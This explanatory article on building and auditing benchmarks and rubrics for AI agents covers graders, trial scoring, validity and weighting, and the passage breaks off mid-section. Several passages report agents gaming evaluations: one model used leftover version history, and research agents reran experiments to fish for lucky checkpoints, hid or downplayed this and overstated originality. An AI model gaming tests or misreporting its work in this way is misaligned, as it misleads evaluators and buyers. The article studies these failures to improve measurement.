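# Designing and Auditing Benchmarks and Rubrics for AI Agents on Open-Ended Tasks

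## What an agent benchmark consists of

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a file system or a command line. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for agents and a rule for scoring their attempts. Companies that build agents publish benchmark scores when they release a product, researchers use the scores to follow progress, and businesses consult them when deciding what to buy.

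Many older tests of AI models consisted of short-answer questions that could be marked with an answer key. An agent may instead produce a repaired program, an altered database or a forty-page report. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) points out that checking such results requires methods designed for the purpose. Evaluators call a task open-ended when it has no single right answer. For example, two consultants can write quite different market reports for the same client, and both can be good.

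### The parts of a task

Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, describe a task as a timed exam with five components. A small invented task has all of them:

- The instruction is the text that the agent receives. Here it reads: "Find the invoices that customers had not fully paid by 31 March, add up what they still owe, and write the total in euros to the file total.txt."
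- The environment is the computer system in which the agent works: a folder with 40 invoices, a spreadsheet of payments, and software that can read both.
- The reference solution is a solution that the benchmark's authors supply and take to be correct. In this case it is a short program that arrives at €18,420.50.
- The grader is whatever decides the score of an attempt. For this task a second program opens total.txt and compares the number in it with the reference.
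- The resource limits are ten minutes, two processor cores and four gigabytes of memory.

A task can be stored as a simple folder. Harbor is a software framework for running agent tests, and its *Overview* describes a task folder with a text file for the instruction, a settings file for the time and memory limits, and separate directories for the environment, the solution and the tests.

The agent never sees the reference solution. Benchmark designers use it mainly to confirm that the task is solvable and that the grader accepts at least one right answer. *SkillsBench* (2026) admits a task only if its reference solution passes every check. This safeguard is useful, but it misses errors that the solution and the grader share. If the task designers overlooked a credit note in the invoice task, both would contain the same wrong total, and every agent that got the sum right would fail.

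Limits on time and turns vary widely between benchmarks. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, stops an attempt after 30 turns or 20 minutes. *PLE* (Han, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 85 professional engineering tasks, gives the agent six hours. A task with a time limit also measures speed, since an agent that works accurately but too slowly fails.

### One trial, from instruction to score

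A trial is one independent attempt by an agent at one task. An agent consists of a language model and a harness, sometimes called a scaffold. The model by itself only turns text into more text, so it cannot open a folder. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and memory. It reads the model's text, carries out any commands in it, and returns the results to the model as new text.

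The trial begins with a fresh copy of the environment. The harness sends the model the instruction and a description of the available tools. The model first replies with a command to list the files in the folder, and the harness runs it and sends back the list. The model then sends a command to extract the text of the invoices, which the harness also runs. A dozen rounds later, the model sends a command that writes 18420.50 to total.txt, then a message that the work is complete, and the harness stops.

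The grader runs after the agent has finished. It opens the file, finds the right total and records a 1. It would have recorded a 0 if the file had been missing or the total wrong. *Meta-Task* (2026) describes this arrangement for command-line tasks, where the tests run at a separate stage after the agent has finished and write a 1 or a 0 to a reward file. Real trials can be much longer than this example. Attempts at the 100 research tasks in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) took 92.3 steps on average.

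Each trial needs a fresh copy so that earlier trials can't affect its result. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that in some internal tests its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the version history left by earlier trials. Those trials were no longer independent, and their average score would have overstated the agent's performance.

The harness takes part in every step, so a score measures the model and harness together, and reporting it with only the model's name leaves out part of the agent. Han and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5 in seven harnesses on the same 85 tasks, and its score ranged from 47.3% to 50.6%. The spread is modest here but can be wider for other models.

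A trial gives the grader a record of the agent's steps, which Anthropic calls the transcript, and the final state of the environment. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent's transcript ends with "Your flight has been booked", but what counts is whether the database contains a reservation. Anthropic advises grading the result rather than the route in most cases, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not anticipate. In some tasks, however, the route matters too. A customer-service agent may reach the correct final state by paying a refund without verifying the customer's identity, which no business would accept, and Anthropic's own sample refund task includes a check that the verification took place.

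### Checks by program and checks by judgement

A program can grade the invoice task because there is one correct number in one known place. Much professional work is harder to check. In one PLE task, the agent must compare a section of a construction cost estimate with the drawings and report the corrections in a memo for an engineer to sign. The memo could take many forms, so a simple program would struggle to find the relevant figures in the prose. It also could not tell whether the explanation around them made sense.

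For tasks like this, benchmark authors write a rubric, which is a list of criteria. A judge, either a person or, increasingly, another AI model, decides whether the attempt meets each criterion. The 44 PLE tasks that engineers wrote from start to finish have 21.4 criteria each on average. Criteria usually have weights. In the memo task, stating the correct subtotal has a weight of 10, while presentation criteria have a weight of 1. The score is the total weight of the criteria that the attempt meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. If a rubric has three criteria with weights 10, 4 and 1, a memo that meets the first and the last scores 11/15, or 73%.

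Programs still grade most agent benchmarks. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) gathered results from 30 agent benchmarks and listed how each is scored. Of these, 21 use only scripts or exact matches with a stored answer, six use only AI judges, one uses human graders, and two use a mixture.

A single task can have both closed and open-ended parts. The subtotal in the engineering memo has exactly one right value, and checking it takes a judge only because it appears in a page of prose. Most open-ended tasks probably contain closed parts like this one, so a good grader often combines programs with judgement.

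### From trials to a benchmark score

When a task has several checks, the benchmark needs a rule for combining them into one result per trial. The strict rule gives a 1 only if every check passes. The lenient rule gives partial credit equal to the share of checks that pass. Krsteski and colleagues applied both rules to the same stored trials and found the largest gap on HarveyAI-Lab, a set of 1,000 legal tasks with about 60 checks each. Only 0.17% of trials succeeded under the strict rule, while the average score under the lenient rule was 29.27%. The ranking of the agents hardly changed, but the comparison included only five agents, so it is weak evidence about benchmarks in general.

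Next comes the average over trials. The same agent can succeed at a task in the morning and fail at it in the afternoon, because the text that a model produces varies from run to run. If $s_{t,j}$ is the result of trial $j$ on task $t$, and the agent makes $n_t$ trials at that task, the task score is the mean

$$\hat p_t = \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{j=1}^{n_t} s_{t,j}$$

and the benchmark score is usually the mean of the task scores over all $N$ tasks:

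$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat p_t$$

Suppose an agent makes four trials at the invoice task and scores 1, 0, 1 and 1. Its task score is the average, 0.75. On a second task, a contract summary that a judge scores with a rubric, it averages 0.60. On a third, a broken spreadsheet, it fails all four trials and scores 0. The benchmark score is (0.75 + 0.60 + 0) / 3 = 0.45, published as 45%.

None of the three tasks has a score near 45%. The average also doesn't measure reliability. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest gets 50%, and so does an agent that solves every task half of the time. The difference matters to a business that needs the same job done correctly every day.

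A total score averaged over many tasks varies less between runs than the score on a single task. In the harness with the best result, Han and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5 through all 85 tasks three times and got 52.0%, 49.3% and 50.6%. On a single task, the gap between the best and worst of three runs averaged 15.4 points across the seven harnesses. The original ranking in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, by contrast, used only one trial for each of its 555 tasks.

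### Three kinds of validity

A benchmark score can be calculated correctly and still misrepresent the agent's ability. Zhu and colleagues break this problem into two links, one between the ability being tested and success at the task, and the other between success at the task and the grader's verdict.

Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. A task is invalid if the invoice folder contains a colleague's note giving the total, because an agent can copy the number without opening an invoice. A task is also invalid if it is impossible, for instance because a file is missing, since even a perfect agent would score 0.

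A benchmark has outcome validity if the grader's verdict shows whether the task was really done. It lacks this if, for example, the grader looks for the characters "18420.50" and rejects a file that contains "18,420.50". *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) offers a good working rule that a grader should test exactly what the task statement declares. Otherwise, it lets bad work through or penalizes agents for requirements that nobody told them about.

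Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the broader ability it is said to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, where a construct is a quantity that nobody can measure directly, such as a personality trait or, in this case, skill at bookkeeping. Construct validity fails if a vendor presents a high score on 200 neatly typed invoices as proof that its agent can run an accounts department.

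Inspecting the tasks and the grader can reveal a leaked answer or an overly strict comparison, but establishing construct validity requires an argument about the world outside the test, which benchmark authors often omit. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark. Most of these benchmarks did not test agents, so the figure describes the wider field and may not hold for newer work on agents.

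### Who uses a score, and for what

The developer, which builds the agent, uses benchmark scores to check whether a change improved it. The vendor, which sells the agent and is often the same company, uses the scores in advertising. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at the European Commission, finds that benchmarks play a central role in the release and marketing of new AI tools.

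The benchmark author writes the tasks and the graders, and treats the scores of well-known agents as evidence about the test. If the leading agents all score close to 100%, the test no longer separates them, while a low top score leaves room to measure improvement.

The evaluator runs the test and reports the result. Developers often evaluate their own products, but an outside organisation can also do it. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, addresses in particular these third-party evaluators, who want scores that other people can rely on.

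The buyer pays for the agent and bears the consequences of its work. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from NIST, the US government's standards institute, includes business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. A buyer uses scores to draw up a shortlist, compare prices, or justify a decision to a board.

One organisation can hold several of these roles. For example, Google's researchers wrote and ran PLE, and the 14 models they tested included Google's own Gemini models.

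A benchmark score reaches a buyer through several people, each relying on the previous person's decisions. A benchmark author defines competence with unpaid invoices as producing the right total from a folder of 40 documents. An evaluator runs the agent four times and records 75%. The vendor's marketing department then writes, "Our agent resolves three out of four receivables cases." This is a benchmark claim, a statement that a product reached a certain score, offered as evidence of what the product can do. A finance director reads it and signs a contract for an agent that will work on scanned invoices in four languages. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) recommends stating such a claim explicitly and deciding what it covers before asking whether the evidence supports it. Here the claim covers receivables in general, but the evidence comes from one task and one set of typed invoices.

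## Why success in open-ended work is hard to specify

The invoice task has one right total, so the person writing its grader only has to get that total right. Suppose the same company asks an agent for a report that recommends one of four suppliers. The finance director will probably recognize a good report when reading it, but it is much harder to describe one in advance precisely enough for someone else to grade with.

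### What makes a good result hard to describe

A fixed grader can reject good work because many different results can be right. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *Introducing FrontierCode* that a sound software repair can fail a test because it uses a different function name or error message. *JADE*, a method for evaluating professional reports, is motivated by a dilemma: a fixed rubric doesn't allow for valid alternative approaches, but an AI judge that adapts to each report gives unstable and biased scores.

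Experts also apply standards they do not write down, often because their colleagues already share them. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) lists some for programmers, such as reusing the project's existing code and writing tests that catch bugs. Requests also leave out context. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarizing an economics article in Spanish. A grader that takes the request literally would reward a list of beginner's vocabulary.

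Grading unstated standards seems to break the rule that a grader should test exactly what the task statement declares. Cognition's answer is to grade what an agent can be expected to infer from the instructions and the existing code. For example, if the request mentions a bug in one part of a program and a sibling part has the same bug, a thorough programmer fixes both. Deciding what an agent can fairly be expected to infer takes judgement, and a good way to check that judgement is to give the task to a competent person who has not seen the criteria. Lu and colleagues do something close to this, with Cognition's researchers solving a random subset of tasks themselves to see whether the instructions are clear and the grading is fair.

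Some requirements become clear only when people compare different attempts. The finance director may not realize that she wants a range for next year's prices until she sees one report that gives a range and another that gives a single figure. Lu and colleagues found that they could judge a rubric for code quality only by comparing a group of solutions and checking whether the scores separated the better ones from the worse.

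Experts can disagree about the same piece of work. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees reached different verdicts on about a quarter of them, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Some of this disagreement is noise, which more reviewers would average out. But if one expert values originality and another values care, averaging their scores produces a standard neither holds, so the benchmark author has to choose whose standard to use.

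The quality of work may also become clear only after it is used. One FrontierCode task requires a single function through which a program prints all its warnings. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and the rest directly to the error output. For now, this prints the same text as the version the maintainer wanted. But if a later programmer changes where the function sends its text, the first line will go to the new place and the rest will still go to the error output. The maintainer made sending every line through the function a condition of passing, which amounts to a prediction about the future of the code. The supplier report has the same problem over a longer period, since the recommended supplier may go bankrupt in two years.

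### What happens when developers optimize for the measure

Nobody can write down the whole goal of an open-ended task, so a benchmark measures a proxy for it. A proxy that works well at first tends to become a worse measure of the goal once developers try to raise the score, which economists call Goodhart's law.

A simple model shows one cause. Let an agent's score be $S = V + E$, where $V$ is the real quality of its work and $E$ is everything else that moves the score, such as luck or a layout that the judge happens to like. A developer builds many versions of the agent. Among them, $V$ and $E$ vary independently and follow normal distributions with variances $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$. If a version scores $d$ points above the average, its expected advantage in real quality is

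$$\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_E^2}\,d$$

If true quality and scoring error have equal variances, a version that scores 10 points above average is, on average, only 5 points better than average. This gap can arise without cheating, because a developer who picks the highest-scoring version is probably picking one that was lucky as well as good.

Deliberate optimization widens the gap, because a developer or a training algorithm can raise $E$ directly wherever that is easier than raising $V$. IFEval, a widely used test of whether models follow instructions, has 25 types of constraint that a program can check, such as word counts and forbidden characters. Mehta and colleagues point out that a model can pass by writing nonsense, as long as it avoids commas and the letter "c".

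Keeping the criteria secret gives only partial protection. *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a limited number of scores from a judge with a hidden rubric and had them work out what the judge preferred. Leading models generally did better with more scores, although Claude Fable 5 did not improve further at the largest budget. This is evidence that agents can learn a hidden stand-in for quality. But pleasing the judge was their only goal, so the experiment doesn't measure how much real quality they would sacrifice for it.

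Training for a type of work can produce real skill. OpenAI's product announcement *GPT-6 Astra* mentions targeted training for professional work, which may well make the model more useful. The training may also resemble what *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares to teaching a student to the SAT, the American university entrance exam. A score on the test the developer trained for can't distinguish real skill from test preparation, but a new test of the same skill might.

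### Ways of specifying success

A rubric is the most flexible proxy for success. The alternatives tie success to something more definite, such as how a program behaves or what a client decides.

Program tests work well when the goal is itself measurable. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, is to replace part of a software library with code that gives matching results at least 5,000 times faster, and a program can check both conditions. But tests miss whatever does not affect a program's behaviour. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) includes 70 refactoring tasks, which involve improving the structure of code without changing what it does. On tests alone, every model would have passed 60% to 80% of these tasks. Pass rates on the essential rubric criteria were about 15 to 40 percentage points lower, because even the best models often left the restructuring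 half done.

An AI judge applied that rubric, so the gap is between two proxies for success. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), agents' work was judged by project maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes enter a project's code. The changes had all passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of software repairs. After adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions, METR found that they would have rejected roughly half. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, could not revise their work after feedback. Current agents may do better, but the result is good evidence that a change can pass tests and still be unacceptable.

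Blind comparison with an expert's work avoids the need to list criteria, because graders can apply standards that nobody has written down. GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, takes its tasks from 44 occupations and has an experienced professional complete each one. Other professionals in the same occupation compare this work with the agent's, without knowing which is which, and decide whether one is better. However, the comparison doesn't establish that either piece is good enough to use. An agent that wins as often as it loses has matched these experts on these tasks, but its rare mistakes may be much more serious than theirs.

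The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released in 2025, tests agents on real freelance projects. Each project includes the brief, the input files and the work that a freelancer delivered. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. This is close to what a buyer wants to know, and it covers the whole delivery, including whether the files open. But the evaluators stand in for a client who can't answer questions or request changes. The verdict is also all-or-nothing, so an agent gets no credit for a draft that would have saved the freelancer half a day.

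Judging work by partial credit can give a very different impression from judging whether the same kind of work is acceptable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests agents on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October 2026, Hong and colleagues reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two in the title, met Epoch's standard for employees.

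FrontierCode 2.0 is meant to measure whether a software maintainer would accept a change, without having the maintainer review every attempt. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, recruited more than 20 maintainers, who spent over 40 hours on each task and turned their standards into criteria. Some criteria are blockers, which a change must meet for a maintainer to accept it. An attempt that fails a blocker scores 0, and any other attempt receives the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Programs and an AI judge apply the criteria, so the score is a prediction of the maintainer's verdict.

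When Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1. SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, and from third to sixth among the eight models compared. The new version has stricter criteria and larger, more varied tasks, and any of these changes could have contributed to the drops. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November and reported a score of 49.1%, the best in the company's comparison. This score is not the share of changes that a maintainer would accept. Failed attempts count as 0 and no attempt can score above 100%, so the share that cleared every blocker must be at least 49.1%, and is probably higher.

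An expert's acceptance of a change is valuable evidence of its quality but doesn't guarantee it, because maintainers make mistakes too. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change in the original project, partly because Cognition repeatedly found overlooked cases in the originals during review. One automated review found a security vulnerability in the original code.

The remaining approach is to measure how much of a known human result an agent can recover. If $B$ is the score of an existing method, $H$ the score of the human improvement and $A$ the agent's score, the share recovered is

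$$R = \frac{A-B}{H-B}$$

If the existing method scores 60, the human method 70 and the agent's method 61.5, the agent has recovered 15% of the human method's gain. This measure is easy to understand, and the human result proves that the improvement was possible. But an agent that made a valuable discovery with no effect on the chosen metric would get no credit.

Agents can do very well on tests like this. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes FrontierCS 2, a test for which Berkeley researchers deleted the key code behind 48 published computer science papers. Agents had five hours, without internet access, to write better code than the original. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 22. The papers are public, so the models may have seen some of the solutions in training. In an earlier test, *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent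 beat the authors' solution to one task in a single run, but such successes were unreliable.

### Two tests of open-ended research

In FrontierCS 2, human researchers had already found the problem, built the surrounding software and shown where a better method would fit. Epoch AI's InnovationEval leaves more of the work to the agent, which has to invent a new method for post-training, the stage that refines a model after its general training. The agent's method is compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique developed by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports on a test of two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access.

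Even a numerical target depends on decisions about what to count. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method slowed training considerably. Comparing scores at similar training times and counting only improvements within the scope of the task reduced the figure to 15%. The method also seems to be copied from earlier techniques. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

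Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. This is the selection effect described above, and the transcripts show that both models recognized it. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them in its own. Both models also presented their methods as more original than they were. Owen and Bye found these problems by checking the work behind the scores.

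The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it, but still did not match the original. Claude Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Evidently, knowing the idea did not make it easy to carry out. These results cover only one human innovation, though, and another might have been easier or harder to rediscover.

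Kirgis and colleagues removed the numerical target as well. They gave an agent the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, then asked the researchers who wrote the papers to review the agent's answers as they would a conference submission. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables changes in character. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw harness. For each paper, it had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPU time for experiments and full access to the web.

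The agents did all the engineering that the research required. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults in their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers fixed one bug in the harness by hand, granted a 24-hour extension and asked for a more readable rewrite. The authors of the original papers then rejected both results:

| Criterion | Personas paper | Tables paper |
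|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The authors liked some of the agents' initial ideas, which resembled their own. But the agents then tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when they failed, and settled for narrower claims. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five. Kirgis and colleagues attribute the failures to poor judgement about what is publishable, uncreative responses to flaws in the research design, reluctance to abandon dead ends, poor awareness of resources, and drift from instructions. Both agents spent less than half of their model budget, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

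The researchers repeated the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, to check whether the original harness had caused the failures. The model spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days and found and used a dataset with real changes in it, but it otherwise failed in similar ways.

The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement by AI is imminent, which could have affected the study's design. The team discloses this and, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expresses interest in adding "adversarial collaborators". Two confident rejections with detailed reasons are still fairly strong evidence about these papers, but much weaker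 evidence about AI research in general or about the more recent models.

### Whether checkable parts are enough

Most of these difficulties would become manageable if evaluators could always break open-ended work into parts and check each one. Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI, which sells expert-written data, make a good case for this view. An expert who rejects a piece of work can usually give reasons, and each reason can become a criterion. The tasks in their ComplexConstraints collection have 10 to 40 criteria each, some of them implicit or subjective. The company trained a small model with such criteria as the reward. On new tasks from the same collection, the share of criteria it met rose by 15.5 percentage points, and it gained 8.4 and 10.1 points on two unseen outside benchmarks.

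If the criteria had captured only superficial features, the improvement should not have carried over so well to the two outside benchmarks. However, both of those benchmarks also use rubrics, so the model may partly have learned how to satisfy rubrics. The study by Kirgis and colleagues unexpectedly gives the case some support. AI reviewers that read the agents' drafts identified many of the same faults as the human authors, including the hand-picked examples, so those faults were evidently specific enough to name.

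In *EXP-Bench*, a test of older agents on AI research experiments, scores for individual aspects such as design reached 20% to 35%, but only 0.5% of attempts produced a complete, working experiment. This gap doesn't show that success requires more than getting each part right. If an experiment has four independent parts and an agent gets each right 27% of the time, it will get all four right $0.27^4 \approx 0.5\%$ of the time. Results like these are still a good reason not to average the scores for the parts.

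A more serious problem is that splitting can lose what the expert cares about. Mehta and colleagues warn against splitting too far, because a confidently wrong answer can then earn partial credit. They recommend using the smallest *meaningful* unit, but deciding what is meaningful takes the same expert judgement that the criteria were supposed to replace. Weighing the parts also takes judgement. The AI reviewers listed the most damaging faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important.

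A rubric's author also cannot list every part of success in advance. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the agent's paper on tables, objected that the agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. The objection is precise and another reader could check it, but nobody would have written it into a rubric before knowing that the agent would make this argument. A general criterion such as "the conclusions follow from the evidence" would cover it, but applying that criterion requires nearly as much expertise as reviewing the paper.

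So the claim fails if "always" means that someone can list the parts before seeing the work. More plausibly, an expert who has seen an attempt can turn most objections to it into checkable statements. *JADE* does this by combining fixed guidance from experts with checks on the specific claims in each report, and it gives no credit to a conclusion that depends on a refuted claim. This would catch a supplier recommendation based on a wrong price, but it would help less with a report that makes only true claims and never mentions that the recommended supplier is the client's main competitor.

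## Writing a rubric and testing it on real attempts

The supplier report doesn't mention that the recommended supplier is the client's main competitor, but a judge can mark it down for this only if the rubric has a criterion about it. An experienced purchasing manager may think of this as part of a vaguer idea, such as "the report should look into who these suppliers really are". The rubric's author has to split that idea into separate requirements, word each one so that a judge can tell whether the report meets it, and decide how much it counts. Grading a few real attempts then helps show whether the rubric works as intended.

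### From an expert's idea to criteria

A judge can give one overall mark or decide each criterion separately. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for grading with rubrics, has the judge decide each one separately by default. With a single mark, a polished layout can influence the judge's opinion of the reasoning, and the developer doesn't learn what to fix.

Each criterion should contain one requirement. The instructions for writing checklists in *JADE* include a bad example, a question about whether a response provides links and analyzes trends. If a response does only one of these, the judge can't correctly answer yes or no. Splitting the question in two solves the problem.

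The judge must also be able to tell from the available evidence whether an attempt meets the criterion. "The report names the owner of each recommended supplier" gives the judge something definite to look for, while "the report understands the supply market" does not. If the named owner must also be correct, the judge needs a company register or web access.

Some criteria will still be impossible to decide for a particular attempt. Rao and Callison-Burch let the judge answer "cannot assess" instead of guessing, and the evaluator chooses in advance how to count that answer. This choice can change the score substantially. Suppose a rubric has criteria weighted 5, 3 and 2, and an attempt meets the two smaller ones, but the judge can't assess the largest. The attempt scores 5/10 if the evaluator counts "cannot assess" as a failure, and 5/5 if the evaluator leaves that criterion out.

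Penalties work best for harmful content in a report, such as recommendations for products outside the range the client asked for. An omission usually needs no penalty, because the report already earns no points for the missing item. A rubric that awards 5 points for naming the owner and deducts 5 for omitting the name counts the same fault twice.

### Weights, penalties and essential conditions

Let $w_i$ be the weight of criterion $i$, with a negative weight for a penalty. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the attempt meets the criterion (or, for a penalty, commits the fault) and 0 if it doesn't. With penalties, the weighted score becomes

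$$S=\frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

The denominator includes only the positive weights, so an attempt that meets every requirement and incurs no penalty scores 1. If penalties push the score below 0, Rao and Callison-Burch set it to 0.

Here is a small rubric for the supplier report, applied to two attempts:

| Criterion | Weight | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a supplier that can deliver the required quantity (essential) | 5 | Yes | No |
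| Compares total costs, including shipping | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Describes the main risks | 2 | No | Yes |
| States a false price (penalty) | −4 | Yes | No |
| Weighted score | | 4/10 | 5/10 |
| Score if missing the essential criterion means zero | | 4/10 | 0 |

Attempt B wins under the weighted score, even though the supplier it recommends can't fill the order. If an attempt that misses the essential criterion scores zero, attempt A wins. The reports and the judge's verdicts are the same in both cases, so which agent looks better depends only on the scoring rule the author chose.

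A larger weight can also reverse the order. If the essential criterion has weight $w$, attempt A earns $w-1$ points and attempt B still earns 5, so A scores higher when $w$ is greater than 6. With a weight of 7, A scores 6/12, but B still scores 5/12, or 42%, for a report with an unusable recommendation. The zero rule fits work in which nothing can make up for the missing element, but a client who mainly wanted the cost comparison might reasonably prefer B.

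In *ResearchRubrics*, a benchmark for agents that search the web and write long reports, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a criterion mandatory if its weight is 4 or 5, positive or negative. Mandatory criteria affect the score more than lighter ones, but failing one doesn't set the whole score to zero. As they point out, a report that scores 60% may have dangerous gaps or may only lack polish. Publishing the mandatory results separately would let readers tell which. FrontierCode avoids this ambiguity by setting the whole score to zero when an attempt fails a blocker.

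A penalty can have the same power. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, a benchmark of 300 agent tasks, calculate the score as

$$S = s_{\text{safety}} \times (0.8\,s_{\text{completion}} + 0.2\,s_{\text{robustness}})$$

The safety term becomes 0 if the agent takes any action the task forbids. In one task, an email asks the agent to notify "Manager Zhang" about a budget review, but the contact list has three people named Zhang. Writing to one of them without asking which is meant breaks the rule, and nine of the 14 models scored zero on all three trials. Ye and colleagues deliberately treat minor and severe breaches alike because, they argue, an agent that takes even one forbidden, irreversible action is unfit for use. This makes sense for a bank transfer but seems harsh for a routine email to the wrong colleague. Ye and colleagues also record the type of each breach, so another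 evaluator could apply milder penalties without rerunning the agents.

The robustness term measures how well an agent recovers from errors that the evaluators introduce on purpose, and it equals 1 if they introduce none. The main results come from runs without such errors, so under this formula an agent that accomplishes nothing and breaks no rule scores 0.2. Reaching the pass mark of 0.75 requires a completion score of only about 0.69.

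### How experts wrote the criteria in ResearchRubrics

ResearchRubrics has 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria, with 20 to 43 criteria per prompt. Creating them took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per prompt. For each prompt, one person wrote the prompt and its criteria, a second gave feedback until both people were satisfied, and a third independently reviewed the final version.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate the process with a prompt about whether social media has done society more good than harm. A rough first criterion gave one point for discussing different subjects, such as politics. The second version required a few key areas and was worth five points. The final version required the report to identify at least five areas of society and listed examples such as mental health and the economy.

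The final wording is much easier to apply, since a judge only has to count five areas. But under yes-or-no grading, a report that argues four areas thoroughly now gets no credit for them, while a report that mentions five in passing gets full marks. Making a criterion more precise often creates this problem, and a reviewer who looks only at the wording can easily miss it.

About 39% of the criteria concern points that the prompt doesn't mention but a well-informed reader would expect, such as the side effects of a medical treatment. Writing these criteria takes knowledge of the subject. The contributors had strong scientific or technical backgrounds and were skilled at designing tasks. They chose subjects they knew but were not specialists in each one. They wrote the criteria without a draft from a language model, because people who review a machine's draft tend to stay close to it.

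The wording of the criteria affected how often an AI judge agreed with human graders. Including short examples in the criteria raised agreement by 0.01 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 under yes-or-no grading. Having a language model expand each criterion to around 100 words lowered agreement by about 0.2. Part of this drop may have occurred because the longer criteria demanded more than the ones the humans had applied. Even so, the result is a good reason to check what has changed whenever a model elaborates on an expert's wording.

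Sharma and colleagues also tried giving half credit when a report partly meets a criterion. In their example, a response earns 5 points for covering enough areas, misses the 3 points available for discussing regulation, and partly commits a fault that carries a 4-point penalty. With half credit, it loses 2 points for the partial fault and scores 3/8. Under yes-or-no grading, a partial fault counts as no fault, so the response scores 5/8. Yes-or-no grading is therefore strict about partly met requirements but lenient about partial faults, which the rubric's author may not intend.

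Longer reports scored somewhat higher, with correlations between length and score of roughly 0.2 to 0.3 for two of the three systems tested. A rubric that mostly lists things to include will tend to favor longer reports, because they have room for more of those things. This is fair if the client wants broad coverage, but if the client wants two pages, the rubric needs a criterion about length.

### Lists and trees of criteria

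In a flat list, the number of criteria about a topic affects how much the topic counts. If the supplier rubric has ten equally weighted criteria about price and two about reliability, price makes up 83% of the score, perhaps only because criteria about price are easier to write.

A hierarchical rubric prevents this by arranging the criteria as a tree. The author first weights the main branches, then divides each branch into smaller parts until every part is a yes-or-no criterion. The score of a branch is the weighted average of the scores directly below it:

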